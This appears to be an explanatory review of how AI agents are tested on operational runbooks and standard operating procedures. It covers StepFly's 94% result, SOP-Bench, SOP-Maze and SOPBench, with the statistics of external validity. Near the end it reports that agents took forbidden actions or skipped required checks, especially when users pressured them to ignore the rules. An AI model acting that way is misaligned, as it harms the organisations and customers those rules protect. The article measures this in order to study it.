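# Do tests of AI agents on common runbooks predict performance on specialised, dependent and judgement-heavy ones?

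## What are runbooks, and how are agents tested on them?

A runbook is a written, step-by-step procedure for handling an incident or a routine operation. Companies that run computer services keep runbooks for tasks as different as restoring a failed database and setting up a new employee's account. Researchers now build agents to carry out these procedures. An agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that works through a task by operating other programs and reading their output. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *StepFly* that one such agent at Microsoft succeeded in about 94% of its test runs. Whether that figure applies to other runbooks depends on what the procedures demand and how the evaluators set up the test.

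### Runbooks and the people who use them

At its simplest, a runbook is a checklist. Amazon Web Services' guidance page *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023) recommends that it also list the required tools and permissions, explain how to handle errors and name someone to contact.

Many runbooks deal with incidents. The University of Florida IT department's *Incident Management* page defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. An on-call engineer responds to incidents, and must be reachable for a set period and start work quickly. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users see directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. The engineer judges how serious the problem is, works towards a fix and brings in other people if necessary (escalation). Google puts the average work per incident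 at six hours, including diagnosis, repair and the written review afterwards.

Runbooks, in the broad sense, go by different names at different companies. AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* reserves "playbook" for a guide that helps an engineer find the cause of a problem, and "runbook" for the procedure that then fixes it. Google's *On-Call* uses "playbook" for instructions on responding to an automated alert, including possible fixes. Microsoft's researchers use "troubleshooting guide" for a document on diagnosing one class of incident.

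*AutoTSG*, a study of Microsoft's runbooks (troubleshooting guides), matched more than 4,000 of them to 17,000 incidents. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,000 severe incidents at the company and found that engineers brought those with a guide under control in 60% less time on average. The guides may not account for the whole difference, since teams tend to write them for problems they have met before.

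Outside incident response, runbooks are usually called standard operating procedures (SOPs). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines an SOP as written instructions for a routine or repetitive activity, and includes an example for sampling surface water. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) gives a short SOP from online retail, for when a seller asks why a product listing is blocked. The support worker checks the seller's account, asks for the listing's number and looks up its status. If the listing is blocked, the worker finds out why, then either opens a ticket to reactivate it or explains the reason to the seller.

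Tool calls let an agent take over such steps. A language model produces only text, so it cannot query a database itself. Instead it writes a structured request, for example the name of a query and the values to fill in. Other software runs the request and passes the result back to the model, which then chooses its next action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent can therefore see only what its tools return about a service.

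### A worked example

Mao and colleagues describe a real Microsoft guide for handling a drop in a large online service's availability, when the service fails to answer some of its users' requests. The guide includes checks for three possible causes: a problem the team already knows about, a fault in newly released code, and trouble in an upstream service, meaning one that this service depends on.

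An exception is an error that a program raises when it cannot continue normally, and the exception stack records which pieces of code were running at that moment. A deployment releases a new version of the software, and a rollback returns the service to the previous version.

| Step | Action | Kind of work | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the leading exception type in the service's logs | Data query | Step 2 |
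| 2 | Compare it with a list of known exceptions | Lookup | Stop if it is on the list; otherwise step 3.1 |
| 3.1 | Look for ongoing deployments | Query to the deployment platform | Step 3.2 if there are any; otherwise step 4.1 |
| 3.2 | Get the relevant code changes | Query to the code platform, with some interpretation of "relevant" | Step 3.3 if there are any; otherwise step 4.1 |
| 3.3 | Retrieve the full exception stack | Data query | Step 3.4 |
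| 3.4 | Compare the stack with the code changes | Interpretation | Recommend a rollback if the exception arose in a recently changed file; otherwise step 4.1 |
| 4.1 | Get availability figures for this service and the upstream one | Data query, partly about another team's system | Step 4.2 |
| 4.2 | Calculate how closely the two sets of figures move together | Calculation, then interpretation | Transfer the ticket to the upstream team if the correlation is high; otherwise call in an engineer |

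Even the plain queries require care. The query in step 1 is 51 lines long, and the engineer has to copy 11 values into it from the incident report, which takes precision but little judgement.

Step 4.2 is harder to classify. It uses the Pearson correlation, which for two series of measurements x and y is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the two services' availability rose and fell together. A computer can calculate r without any understanding of the incident. Concluding that the upstream service caused the drop is a further inference, because a network fault that hit both services at once would also produce a high r. The transfer is a reasonable rule for sending the ticket to the right people, but it falls short of proof.

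The guide's four end points are a known issue, a recommended rollback, a transfer to the upstream team and a call to an engineer. Mao and colleagues point out that reaching an end point does not necessarily mean the incident is resolved. After a transfer, the service may still be failing while another team begins its own investigation. A call to an engineer means the guide has no explanations left, but an agent that gets there by the right route has still followed the guide correctly.

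The upstream service was the cause in about 72.7% of this guide's incidents, so a rule that always blamed it would name the right cause just as often without checking any logs. A score for correct conclusions therefore means little unless the reader knows how often each conclusion occurs.

### Four kinds of test

Evaluators test agents in four main ways, which differ in how much of the world they hold still.

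In a replay, the agent works on past incidents that engineers have already explained, so the evidence and the right answer are both fixed. Mao and colleagues tested their agent on 80 past incidents, and *CTBench* (2026), a test on faults in telecom networks, gives agents recorded output from network equipment. The great advantage of replaying production incidents is that the faults really happened. But if the agent decides to restart a server, we cannot tell from the record whether the restart would have helped, so replay is much better suited to diagnosis than to repair. In their survey of the field, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) add that production records over-represent incidents that somebody noticed and documented.

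Simulation replaces the real systems with mock tools, small programs that return prepared answers. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,811 tasks of this kind in ten business areas, including patient intake and the classification of dangerous goods. A language model drafted the procedures, data and tools, and human experts checked them. Simulation lets evaluators hold everything constant except the agent's behaviour and create awkward situations on demand. Kulkarni, for example, assembled 220 simulated customer chats by randomly combining user replies, including gibberish, with system responses that included errors. However, a mock tool fails only in the ways its designers thought of.

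A live test system is a working copy of a service in which the evaluators plant a fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers 90 such problems. The agent first submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the service has recovered. The evaluators choose the application and the fault, but the agent's actions also affect what happens next. In one problem, the service has a connection time limit of only 50 milliseconds and can retry each failed request up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief strain on the processors can make every request time out and retry, and the retries keep the service down after the strain has passed. The agent can try a remedy and see whether the retries stop, which is impossible with a recording. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) plants a stream of faults instead, and uses a random seed to reproduce the same sequence for every agent.

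Live tests of this kind often measure something slightly different from following a runbook. The agents in Clark and colleagues' test start with the service's monitoring data and controls but no written procedure, so their scores reflect general troubleshooting skill more than the ability to follow one.

Finally, evaluators can observe the agent in production, on real incidents as they arrive. In shadow mode, the agent investigates and proposes actions but changes nothing. Evaluators willing to accept more risk can let it make small changes that engineers can reverse. Microsoft runs a prototype of Mao and colleagues' agent on incoming incidents, and engineers review its conclusions before acting. Testing in production is more realistic than the other methods, but evaluators can't choose the incidents or their order, and nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Evaluators also can't rerun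 the same incident without the agent to see what difference it made.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on agents in network and IT operations. They found that the evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change the systems they work on.

### External validity

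External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases, settings and conditions that nobody tested. It is separate from repeatability. Running an agent three times on the same guides shows how consistent its performance is on those guides, but not how well it would perform on others.

Zhao and colleagues order tests by how much interaction and risk they involve, and argue that claims about an agent should not go beyond the highest level at which it was tested. By that standard, good diagnosis of replayed incidents would not support any claim about repairing live ones.

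An agent's average score also depends on which cases the test includes. Clark and colleagues found that agents handled faults in the application itself well but did markedly worse on other kinds of failure, with differences of up to 40% in end-to-end results. An average over mostly application faults would have hidden this. Collections of runbooks can be skewed in the same way, because organisations have good reasons to automate the easy ones first. AWS, for example, advises teams to start with runbooks that are short and frequently used. The first runbooks available to an evaluator are therefore probably not typical of the rest.

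Mao and colleagues chose frequently used guides, and they warn that their results may not extend to procedures that are highly specialised, depend on external systems, or need human judgement.

A specialised procedure draws on knowledge or tools that few people use. The telecom tasks in *CTBench* are an example, since each equipment maker has its own commands. An external dependency is a system outside the agent's control that a step must query or change. The log database in the availability guide technically counts, but the company runs it and engineers rely on it daily. A supplier's website that sometimes stops responding is much harder to deal with.

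People need judgement to follow a runbook when its text does not settle what to do. Nandi and colleagues reproduce part of a real clinic's procedure for registering patients, which requires insurance to be verified at two steps but does not explain how to verify it or why it must be done twice. Clinic staff can probably work this out from experience, but an agent has only the text and its tools.

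A single runbook can be specialised, dependent and judgement-heavy. For example, it might cover a payment that failed overnight between a company and its bank. The engineer has to read a banking message format that few colleagues know, query the bank's own status service, and decide whether to resend money that may already have arrived. If an agent gets this wrong, an evaluator can't tell from the failure alone which difficulty caused it. The evaluator would also need to test the agent on runbooks that each have only one of the difficulties.

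## What does a 94% success rate on fifteen selected guides establish?

The 94% figure comes from StepFly, an agent tested on runbooks with few of these difficulties. Mao and colleagues at Microsoft and Tsinghua University published the system in July 2026. They explain how they chose and prepared the test cases, so readers can work out which other runbooks the figure might apply to.

### How StepFly works

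Before any incident happens, StepFly uses a language model to turn the guide into a graph, in which each step is a node and each possible move between steps is an edge. Some edges have conditions. In the availability guide described above, step 3.1 (look for ongoing deployments) leads to step 3.2 (get the code changes) if there is a deployment, and to step 4.1 if there isn't. The guide's authors then check the graph.

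To see how much checking this takes, Mao and colleagues compared the model's graphs with versions that engineers had corrected. The model identified about 99% of the steps, but about 9% of the edges it drew were wrong, and it missed about 4% of the real ones.

StepFly also prepares database queries in advance. The 92 guides in the team's wider study contain 405 query templates, which average 27 lines and have gaps for details such as the incident's start time. An agent that writes out such a query itself may drop a condition or get the syntax wrong. StepFly therefore turns each template into a plugin, a small program that takes the missing values and returns the finished query. If a template restricts the search to one group of servers, the agent supplies only the group's name.

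When an incident arrives, a scheduler loads the guide with its graph and plugins, and assigns steps to executors, which are language-model agents that each work on a single step. An executor receives the incident report, the guide and the results so far, and calls tools until it has finished the step. It then marks each outgoing edge as enabled or disabled. The scheduler starts a step once every edge leading into it has been marked and at least one is enabled. For example, if the executor for step 3.1 finds no deployment, it enables the edge to step 4.1 and disables the edge to step 3.2, so the agent can't examine code changes that don't exist.

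The executors share a memory because one step often uses another's data. For example, the tool in step 4.1 saves both services' availability figures in the memory and gives the model only labels and a few sample rows. The program in step 4.2 then loads the full figures by their labels, so the model never has to copy out long columns of numbers. In one incident, a table of 394 rows took up fewer than 200 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads).

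The graph also lets independent steps run at the same time. Engineers found seven guides in the test set that they could adapt this way. With up to five executors, the running time fell by 33% to about 70%.

The graph and the plugins handle most of the planning and query-writing, but the model still has to interpret the results of a step, for example by deciding whether a code change is relevant to the incident.

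### From 50,000 guides to fifteen

Microsoft had more than 50,000 guides when *AutoTSG* appeared in 2022. Mao and colleagues studied 92 of them, from nine teams, and chose guides that engineers had recently applied to many incidents on high-traffic services. This selection leaves out rarely used guides, which were common in the *AutoTSG* data. Of about 4,800 guides that engineers used over four months, some 53% were used for only one incident and 8% for ten or more.

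Mao and colleagues also kept only guides that rely on common data sources: service logs, performance measurements and the platforms that engineers use to release code. They excluded specialised tools because these are complicated to log in to and manage. This would have ruled out any guide that requires querying a supplier's system or a tool that one team built for itself. They call their selection representative, which is fair for length, since the guides run from 3 steps to 30, but not for external dependencies, because the selection rule excludes most of them.

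For the test, the team picked 15 widely used guides with an average of nine steps. They cover drops in availability, slow responses, failed data pipelines and unusual request volumes. Experienced engineers then rewrote all 15 for clarity, because most of the 92 guides had defects that made them unsuitable for automation. Rewriting removes gaps that the agent would otherwise have to fill. It can also remove judgement. For example, an engineer who replaces "if the error rate looks high" with a number decides in advance what counts as high.

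The 80 past incidents can't include unexplained ones, because those have no right answer to compare with. The agent's tools only read and analyse data, so the test also doesn't cover mistakes an agent could make while changing a live service.

Finally, the test starts from the matching guide. In the demonstration that Mao and colleagues released with their code, a configuration file matches each incident to its guide. On-call engineers have to find the guide themselves. *How to mitigate the incident?* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a study of 18 Microsoft services, found that engineers spent about 36% of the total time to mitigation locating the guide. Only 27% of incidents had a guide on record.

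Jiang and colleagues also built a recommender, whose first suggestion was the right guide for 80.3% of incidents. If StepFly relied on it and the two systems' errors were unrelated, StepFly would start with the right guide and follow it correctly in about 76% of incidents (0.803 × 0.944). A recommender built today would probably do better than this one from 2020, but its errors would still add to the agent's own.

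### The results

A run counts as a success only if both the sequence of steps and the final conclusion match what a human expert recorded. This rule is demanding because an agent that always blamed the upstream service would fail on the steps even when it named the right cause.

Mao and colleagues compared StepFly with two general-purpose designs, ReAct and TaskWeaver. ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. TaskWeaver uses two agents and keeps data in a running program instead of the conversation. The team also tested StepFly without its query plugins.

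| Success rate (%) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71.25 | 61.25 | 66.88 | 72.50 |
| TaskWeaver | 80.00 | 68.12 | 72.50 | 80.62 |
| StepFly without query plugins | 91.88 | 73.75 | 81.88 | 85.62 |
| StepFly | 94.38 | 84.38 | 92.50 | 88.75 |

ReAct mostly failed by writing incorrect queries or stopping halfway, often after stating the next action without calling the tool. TaskWeaver mostly failed by carrying out the wrong steps. The graph addresses both stopping early and taking wrong steps, which fits StepFly's large gain even without plugins. The plugins add only 2.5 points with GPT-4.1, or two incidents out of 80, but more than ten points with GPT-4o. Mao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to stronger models' ability to write queries unaided.

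These models are now old. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced major gains over GPT-4o in coding and instruction following, but the version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI still offers dates from April 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A current model would probably score higher on the same 80 incidents, and the plugins might matter even less.

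Mao and colleagues describe each figure in the table as the mean of three experiments, but eight of the 16 figures can't come from three runs of 80 incidents. For example, the top result is reported as 94.38%, while the nearest possible scores from 240 attempts are 226/240 (94.17%) and 227/240 (94.58%). All 16 figures fit 160 attempts, the total from two runs, and 94.38% equals 151/160. Perhaps the team averaged two runs for this table, or used a calculation that it doesn't describe. The discrepancy hardly affects the size of the scores, and the number of incidents and guides is the same either way.

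### Why the comparison is sturdier than the score

All four methods ran on the same incidents. If clear guides and reliable data help every method equally, they raise all the scores without changing the gaps between them. The gap between StepFly and ReAct could then hold on harder guides where both score well below 94%.

Testing on the same cases also makes the gap more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between two systems A and B on n shared questions as

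Var(difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two systems tend to score low on the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, testing both systems on the same questions halves the variance of the difference between their scores.

There is good evidence that rankings are more stable than scores when test conditions change. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used subsets of the tasks in eight agent tests to predict how agents would do on the full tests. Under every way of splitting the data, the best predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions of scores were much less robust. They accounted for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting, but only 65% for agents built on unfamiliar software. The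 tasks still came from the same tests, however, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of task. Image recognition offers a closer parallel. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that error rates on the ImageNet collection don't carry over reliably to other collections, although models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere.

Rankings can also change when a system's advantage depends on the test conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent tests and separated the effect of the language model from that of the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Rankings of complete systems had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For rankings of the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models benefited more than others from particular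 scaffolds.

In StepFly's results, Grok-3 is slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 when both use ReAct or TaskWeaver, but almost six points behind when both use StepFly. The four methods rank in the same order for every model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 15 customer-service tasks. ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models, but the ranking of the models depended on the scaffold.

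The kind of guide could matter in the same way. The team's writing guidelines require each step to state every possible next step and its condition, which StepFly needs to build its graph. StepFly might build a wrong graph from a guide made up of loose notes, and its executor, confined to that graph, would have less freedom than ReAct to find another route. The query plugins also wouldn't help with a guide that has no query templates. The comparison is good evidence that StepFly beats ReAct on clear guides built around queries, but its lead could shrink or reverse on other guides.

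### Repeated runs and new guides

Even perfect agreement between repeated runs doesn't show how an agent will perform on new guides. An agent could always succeed on fourteen guides and always fail on the fifteenth. If every guide has the same number of incidents, it would score 93% in every run. On another fifteen guides, it might always fail on three and always succeed on the rest, scoring 80% in every run.

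Miller expresses the point by dividing the variance of an average score into two parts:

Var(score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs per question. The agent's long-run success rate on a question is x, so Var(x) reflects how much questions differ in difficulty. E(σ²) is the average variance between runs on the same question, and more runs reduce only its contribution to the total variance. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also recommends separating the variance between tasks from the variance within them.

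In StepFly's test the incidents are themselves grouped by guide, which adds a third part. If the incidents are spread evenly,

Var(score) ≈ V(guide)/15 + V(incident)/80 + V(run)/(80K)

Extra runs shrink only the last term, and extra incidents on the same guides shrink only the last two. The first term matters most to a team wondering about a guide of its own, and only testing more guides shrinks it. Hardy and colleagues prove that the reliability of rankings has a similar limit. When the main problem was that too few scaffolds had been compared, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10.

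This matters when reading published margins of error. For example, Mao and colleagues report an overall score of 94.89 ± 0.67 for extracting graphs, where the 0.67 is the variation between three experiments.

### How much evidence is in 80 incidents?

Two incidents on the same guide are not independent evidence because they share the rewritten text, the graph and the query plugins. One wrong edge in the graph can cause errors in every incident whose path includes it.

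The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the results within a guide are. At r = 0, incidents on the same guide resemble each other no more than any other incidents do. At r = 1, they all succeed or all fail together. The effective number of cases is

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where n is the total number of incidents and m is the number per guide. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to a language model's repeated judgements of one item. For StepFly, n is 80 and m averages 80/15, or 5.33. At r = 0.2 this gives 80/1.87, or about 43 effective cases, and at r = 0.5 it gives 80/3.17, or about 25.

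The table shows what this does to the 95% confidence interval around StepFly's 94.38%.

| r | Effective cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 87% to 98% |
| 0.2 | 43 | 83% to 98% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 78% to 99% |
| 1 | 15 | 72% to 99% |

These are Wilson intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found them more accurate than the textbook formula for small samples and high scores. With 25 cases, the textbook formula would put the upper limit at 103%. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few groups, which would widen the intervals slightly.

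The values of r here are illustrative, and a team with results for each guide could estimate the real one. Clustering can be severe. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for it tripled the standard error.

An uneven spread of incidents across guides lowers the effective number further. If one busy guide supplied 24 of the 80 incidents and the others four each, the effective number at r = 0.2 would drop from 43 to about 29. Even a large set of incidents can contain few effective cases if it covers few guides. Microsoft's earlier *FLASH* study tested an agent on 250 production incidents from only five workflows. If those incidents were spread evenly, they would amount to about 23 effective cases at r = 0.2, roughly half of StepFly's 43, even though FLASH used three times as many incidents.

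Clustering also affects the comparison between methods. With GPT-4.1 and r = 0.2, StepFly's 14-point lead over TaskWeaver is probably real, since it is about twice its standard error even before allowing for the extra precision from testing both methods on the same incidents. The 2.5-point gain from the plugins is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The formulas for these intervals assume that the guides were drawn at random, but Mao and colleagues selected theirs for frequent use and common data sources and then had them rewritten. Any interval calculated from these results, even the widest, therefore applies only to new guides that resemble the fifteen, not to guides that the selection rules would have excluded.

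### The case for starting with frequent guides

Mao and colleagues accept this limit: alongside their warning about specialised, dependent and judgement-heavy guides, they call for tests on a more varied set.

Frequently used guides were still a sensible place to start. In *AutoTSG*'s data, engineers used the busiest 8% of guides, about 380, to handle at least 3,800 incidents in four months. They used about 2,500 others only once each. A company that automates the busiest guides first therefore saves more work for each guide it has to rewrite and check.

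Frequently used guides are also much easier to test, because there are more past incidents that engineers have already explained. A guide used once every four months would take almost two years to accumulate five such incidents.

However, a count of incidents gives a brief slowdown the same weight as a major outage. In *AutoTSG*'s data, engineers used only 30 guides for outages, the most severe class of incident. *AutoTSG* notes that outages are less frequent and may need deeper analysis. A company that works through its guides strictly in order of frequency could leave some of those 30 until last.

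## Do results carry over to specialised or rarely used procedures?

Companies have many runbooks that their engineers rarely use, and some that only specialists can follow. Rarely used procedures are often specialised, but not always. Renewing a security certificate is simple but may happen only once a year, while a telecom engineer may use one manufacturer's specialised commands every day. Evidence about specialised procedures is therefore not enough to show how agents perform on rarely used ones.

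### How specialisation could lower success

Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) described in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* how much local knowledge a diagnosis at Microsoft requires. To search a service's logs, an engineer has to know a specialised query language and which database holds the relevant records. Even a veteran may need several years on a team to become good at diagnosing its services. A language model has also probably seen little similar incident data in training, because companies keep it confidential.

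Specialised rules can also contradict what a model has learnt elsewhere. *GuideBench*, which tests how well agents follow the guidelines of particular fields, notes that these guidelines may conflict with common sense and change often. For example, restarting a stuck program usually does no harm, but a guide for one database might forbid it because recovery takes hours.

The available actions also differ between platforms. On a serverless platform, a cloud provider runs the customer's code on demand and manages the machines. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers there generally can't restart a specific instance of their program, and that the decisive evidence may stay inside the provider's systems. An agent that has done well on services where it could restart instances would need a different approach.

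These arguments are plausible, but researchers have measured some of the possible causes much better than others.

| Possible cause of failure | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar terms, rules and query languages | Logs that need a company's own query language | Mostly argued |
| Specialised tools | One rarely used tool among dozens of similar ones | Effect of surplus tools measured on one procedure |
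| Long or branching paths | A procedure with dozens of possible end points | Measured, with mixed results |
| Few past cases | An error in the text that nobody has run into yet | Argued, although the benefit of correcting procedures is measured |
| No fitting guide | A new kind of failure | Measured in tests that give the agent no guide |

### SOP-Bench

SOP-Bench covers a much wider range of subjects than StepFly's test. For each procedure, an industry expert wrote a first draft and described the steps needed to process a request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 turned these into a data schema, which lists the permitted inputs and outcomes. The patient intake schema, for instance, limits smoking status to never, former or current. The model then revised the procedure to match the schema, generated the cases and wrote the tools' code. Experts checked the output of each stage.

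Nandi and colleagues also added difficulties, including redundant details, vaguely worded thresholds, irrelevant data and tools that do nearly the same job as the right one.

In the first version, from 2025, agents succeeded on average in 27% of tasks with function calling and 48% with ReAct. Function calling here means that the model requests tools in a loop until it has an answer, without ReAct's written reasoning between calls. The revision published in August 2026 adds three procedures of 200 tasks each, bringing the total to 2,411, and its scores are much higher. The best average is 72.4%, for Claude 4 Opus with ReAct.

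Better models can't explain the whole rise, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model, averages about 65% with either design in the revised results. The new procedures explain little of it, since Claude 4 Opus with ReAct still averages about 69% on the original ten procedures. Changes to the agents or the tasks probably account for much of the difference, so the two sets of averages don't reliably measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

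Nandi and colleagues stress that newer models don't always do better, and contrast Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Opus is the larger type of model, so comparing the two Sonnets is fairer. From version 4 to 4.5, Sonnet's average fell from 68.7% to 63.3% with ReAct but barely changed with function calling (67.8% to 67.5%). The drop therefore has as much to do with how the model and the agent design fit together as with the model itself.

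Success rates vary widely around the averages. The table gives Claude 4 Opus's success rates alongside the best result from any combination of model and design. Three experts rated each procedure's complexity from 1 to 10.

| Procedure | Tools | Complexity | Function calling (%) | ReAct (%) | Best result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 4.3 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Email intent | 4 | 5.3 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
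| Referral abuse, easy | 3 | 6.3 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 6.7 | 45 | 97 | 99 |
| Referral abuse, hard | 6 | 8.7 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Video classification | 25 | 8.3 | 79 | 94 | 95 |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 5.0 | 73 | 83 | 87 |
| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 4.7 | 56 | 65 | 69 |
| Traffic spoofing | 6 | 6.8 | 79 | 60 | 86 |
| Customer service | 10 | 9.0 | 56 | 56 | 79 |
| Video annotation | 26 | 9.7 | 37 | 38 | 58 |
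| Know your business | 8 | 8.3 | 43 | 31 | 58 |
| Content flagging | 4 | 7.7 | 36 | 27 | 60 |

How specialised a procedure's subject sounds is a poor predictor of success. Aircraft inspection is a specialised subject, yet one agent got 99% of its cases right. No agent got more than 60% right on content flagging (deciding what to do about reported posts), although it involves only four tools and a subject covered in every model's training data. The experts' ratings predict success a little better. They correlate with Claude 4 Opus's ReAct scores at about −0.48, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between procedures.

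Some of the variation comes from faults in the test. Warehouse inspection has one of the lowest complexity ratings but mediocre scores. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) traced a bug in the task's barcode tool, which decides if a barcode matches based on whether the order number is odd or even. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully would therefore score about 59%, ten points below the best published result.

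SOP-Bench is much broader than a test of fifteen Microsoft guides, but its makers chose the procedures, had a model rewrite them to fit the data, and kept only cases with unambiguous logic. The texts are short, averaging about 1,400 tokens, and each comes with a description of every tool it needs. An agent can therefore work on an unfamiliar subject without facing an undocumented database or a query language that one team invented. The tools look up stored replies, so the agent never has to deal with a slow or overloaded system. A high score on aircraft inspection is good evidence that an agent can apply written rules about aircraft, but much weaker evidence that it can do the work of an airline's maintenance department.

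### Tools, length and branching

Nandi and colleagues tested whether surplus tools cause failures on the video annotation procedure. With all 26 tools available, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 20.8% of tasks. When they removed the 20 tools that the procedure doesn't need, its success rate rose to 37%. Nothing else changed, so the surplus tools must have caused the difference. This matters for specialised runbooks because a company-wide agent may have hundreds of tools, while any one runbook needs only a few.

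Surplus tools don't always do this much damage. In the 2025 version of SOP-Bench, agents called a wrong tool in every run of the video classification procedure. In the revision, Claude 4 Sonnet got 95% of that procedure's cases right with 25 tools available. Even with the right six tools, the agent failed most of the annotation tasks, so something besides surplus tools makes that procedure hard.

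The two referral-abuse procedures differ in complexity, but in both the agent must decide whether somebody is exploiting a scheme that rewards customers for recruiting others. The easy one has three tools and three possible outcomes, while the hard one has six tools and seven outcomes and requires the agent to consider past violations and patterns over time. Averaged over all models and agent designs, success fell from 94% on the easy one to 84% on the hard one. Claude 4 Opus scored about the same on both, but took 34% longer on the hard one with ReAct and 51% longer with function calling.

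The effects of length and branching are hard to separate. The hard referral procedure has 28 steps and 12 decision points. Video annotation has 8 steps and 2 decision points but much more text, and agents did far worse on it. Nandi and colleagues suggest that extracting details from long documents may be harder for agents than following conditions. They acknowledge that the two procedures differ in subject and number of tools, so the comparison can't confirm this.

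*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares two shapes of procedure. It contains 397 tasks built around 23 business scenarios from the records of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The procedures average about 5,000 tokens, several times the length of those in SOP-Bench. The model reads a procedure and an input, often a customer conversation, and must choose the right response or decision without calling any tools.

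A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100 including the credit for format, but it answered only 132 tasks correctly, about a third.

Ten of the scenarios are deep, with long chains of dependent steps. The other thirteen are wide, with at most three levels but about 58 end points on average. DeepSeek's model scored 64 on the deep procedures and 32 on the wide ones, even though each step in a long chain is another chance to go wrong. This suggests that choosing among many similar options can be as hard as following a long chain of steps. However, the wide procedures also involve different work, such as extracting information and analysing complaints, which may explain part of the gap.

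Wang and colleagues sorted the best model's wrong answers into three types, and some answers had more than one:

- **Wrong route** (177 cases). The model took the wrong branch or skipped a required step. It often followed a general rule and overlooked a specific exception, such as an instruction to give step 9 priority over step 3.
- **Misread conversation** (166 cases). In one scenario, a customer threatened to complain and later decided to let the matter go, but models still recorded a complaint.
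- **Calculation error** (60 cases). The model got a time or a sum wrong.

The version that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps the 397 tasks and counts 3,422 subtasks within them.

Branching can also undermine a method that works well on simpler procedures. Schabert and Peters tested agents that saw only one step at a time, and counted a correct answer only if the agent had called at least half of the expected tools. Compared with showing the whole procedure, showing one step at a time raised success by almost 40 points on traffic spoofing, but lowered it by about 22 points on video classification and by 14 on the hard referral procedure. Success fell on those two because the agents couldn't look ahead. StepFly's executors each work on a single step but can read the whole guide, so they may avoid this problem.

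### Familiar services with strict rules

Agents can fail even when the setting is familiar. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents respect conditions when they act for customers. It is a different project from the similarly named SOP-Bench. The current version of SOPBench has 167 tools in seven areas of customer service. The first version, called *AgentOrca*, had 663 tasks in five areas: a bank, a vehicle licensing office, a library, a healthcare service and an online market.

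Every action requires one check, several checks together, any one of a set, or a chain of checks in a fixed order. To renew someone's vehicle insurance, for example, the agent must first confirm that they have a registered vehicle and then that it is currently insured. The agent reads these rules as ordinary text, and a separate program enforces them in code and works out what should have happened.

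A run passes only if the agent took no forbidden action, left the database in the right state and carried out every required check before acting. An agent that skips a check therefore fails even if it guesses correctly. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks in the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. Results were worse when the rules were more complex or when the user pressed the agent to ignore them. Under such pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare fell to 25%.

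Which areas were harder depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72% at the bank and 50% at the licensing office, while GPT-4o scored 65% and 81%. A company therefore can't rely on a single difficulty ranking of its procedures for every model.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

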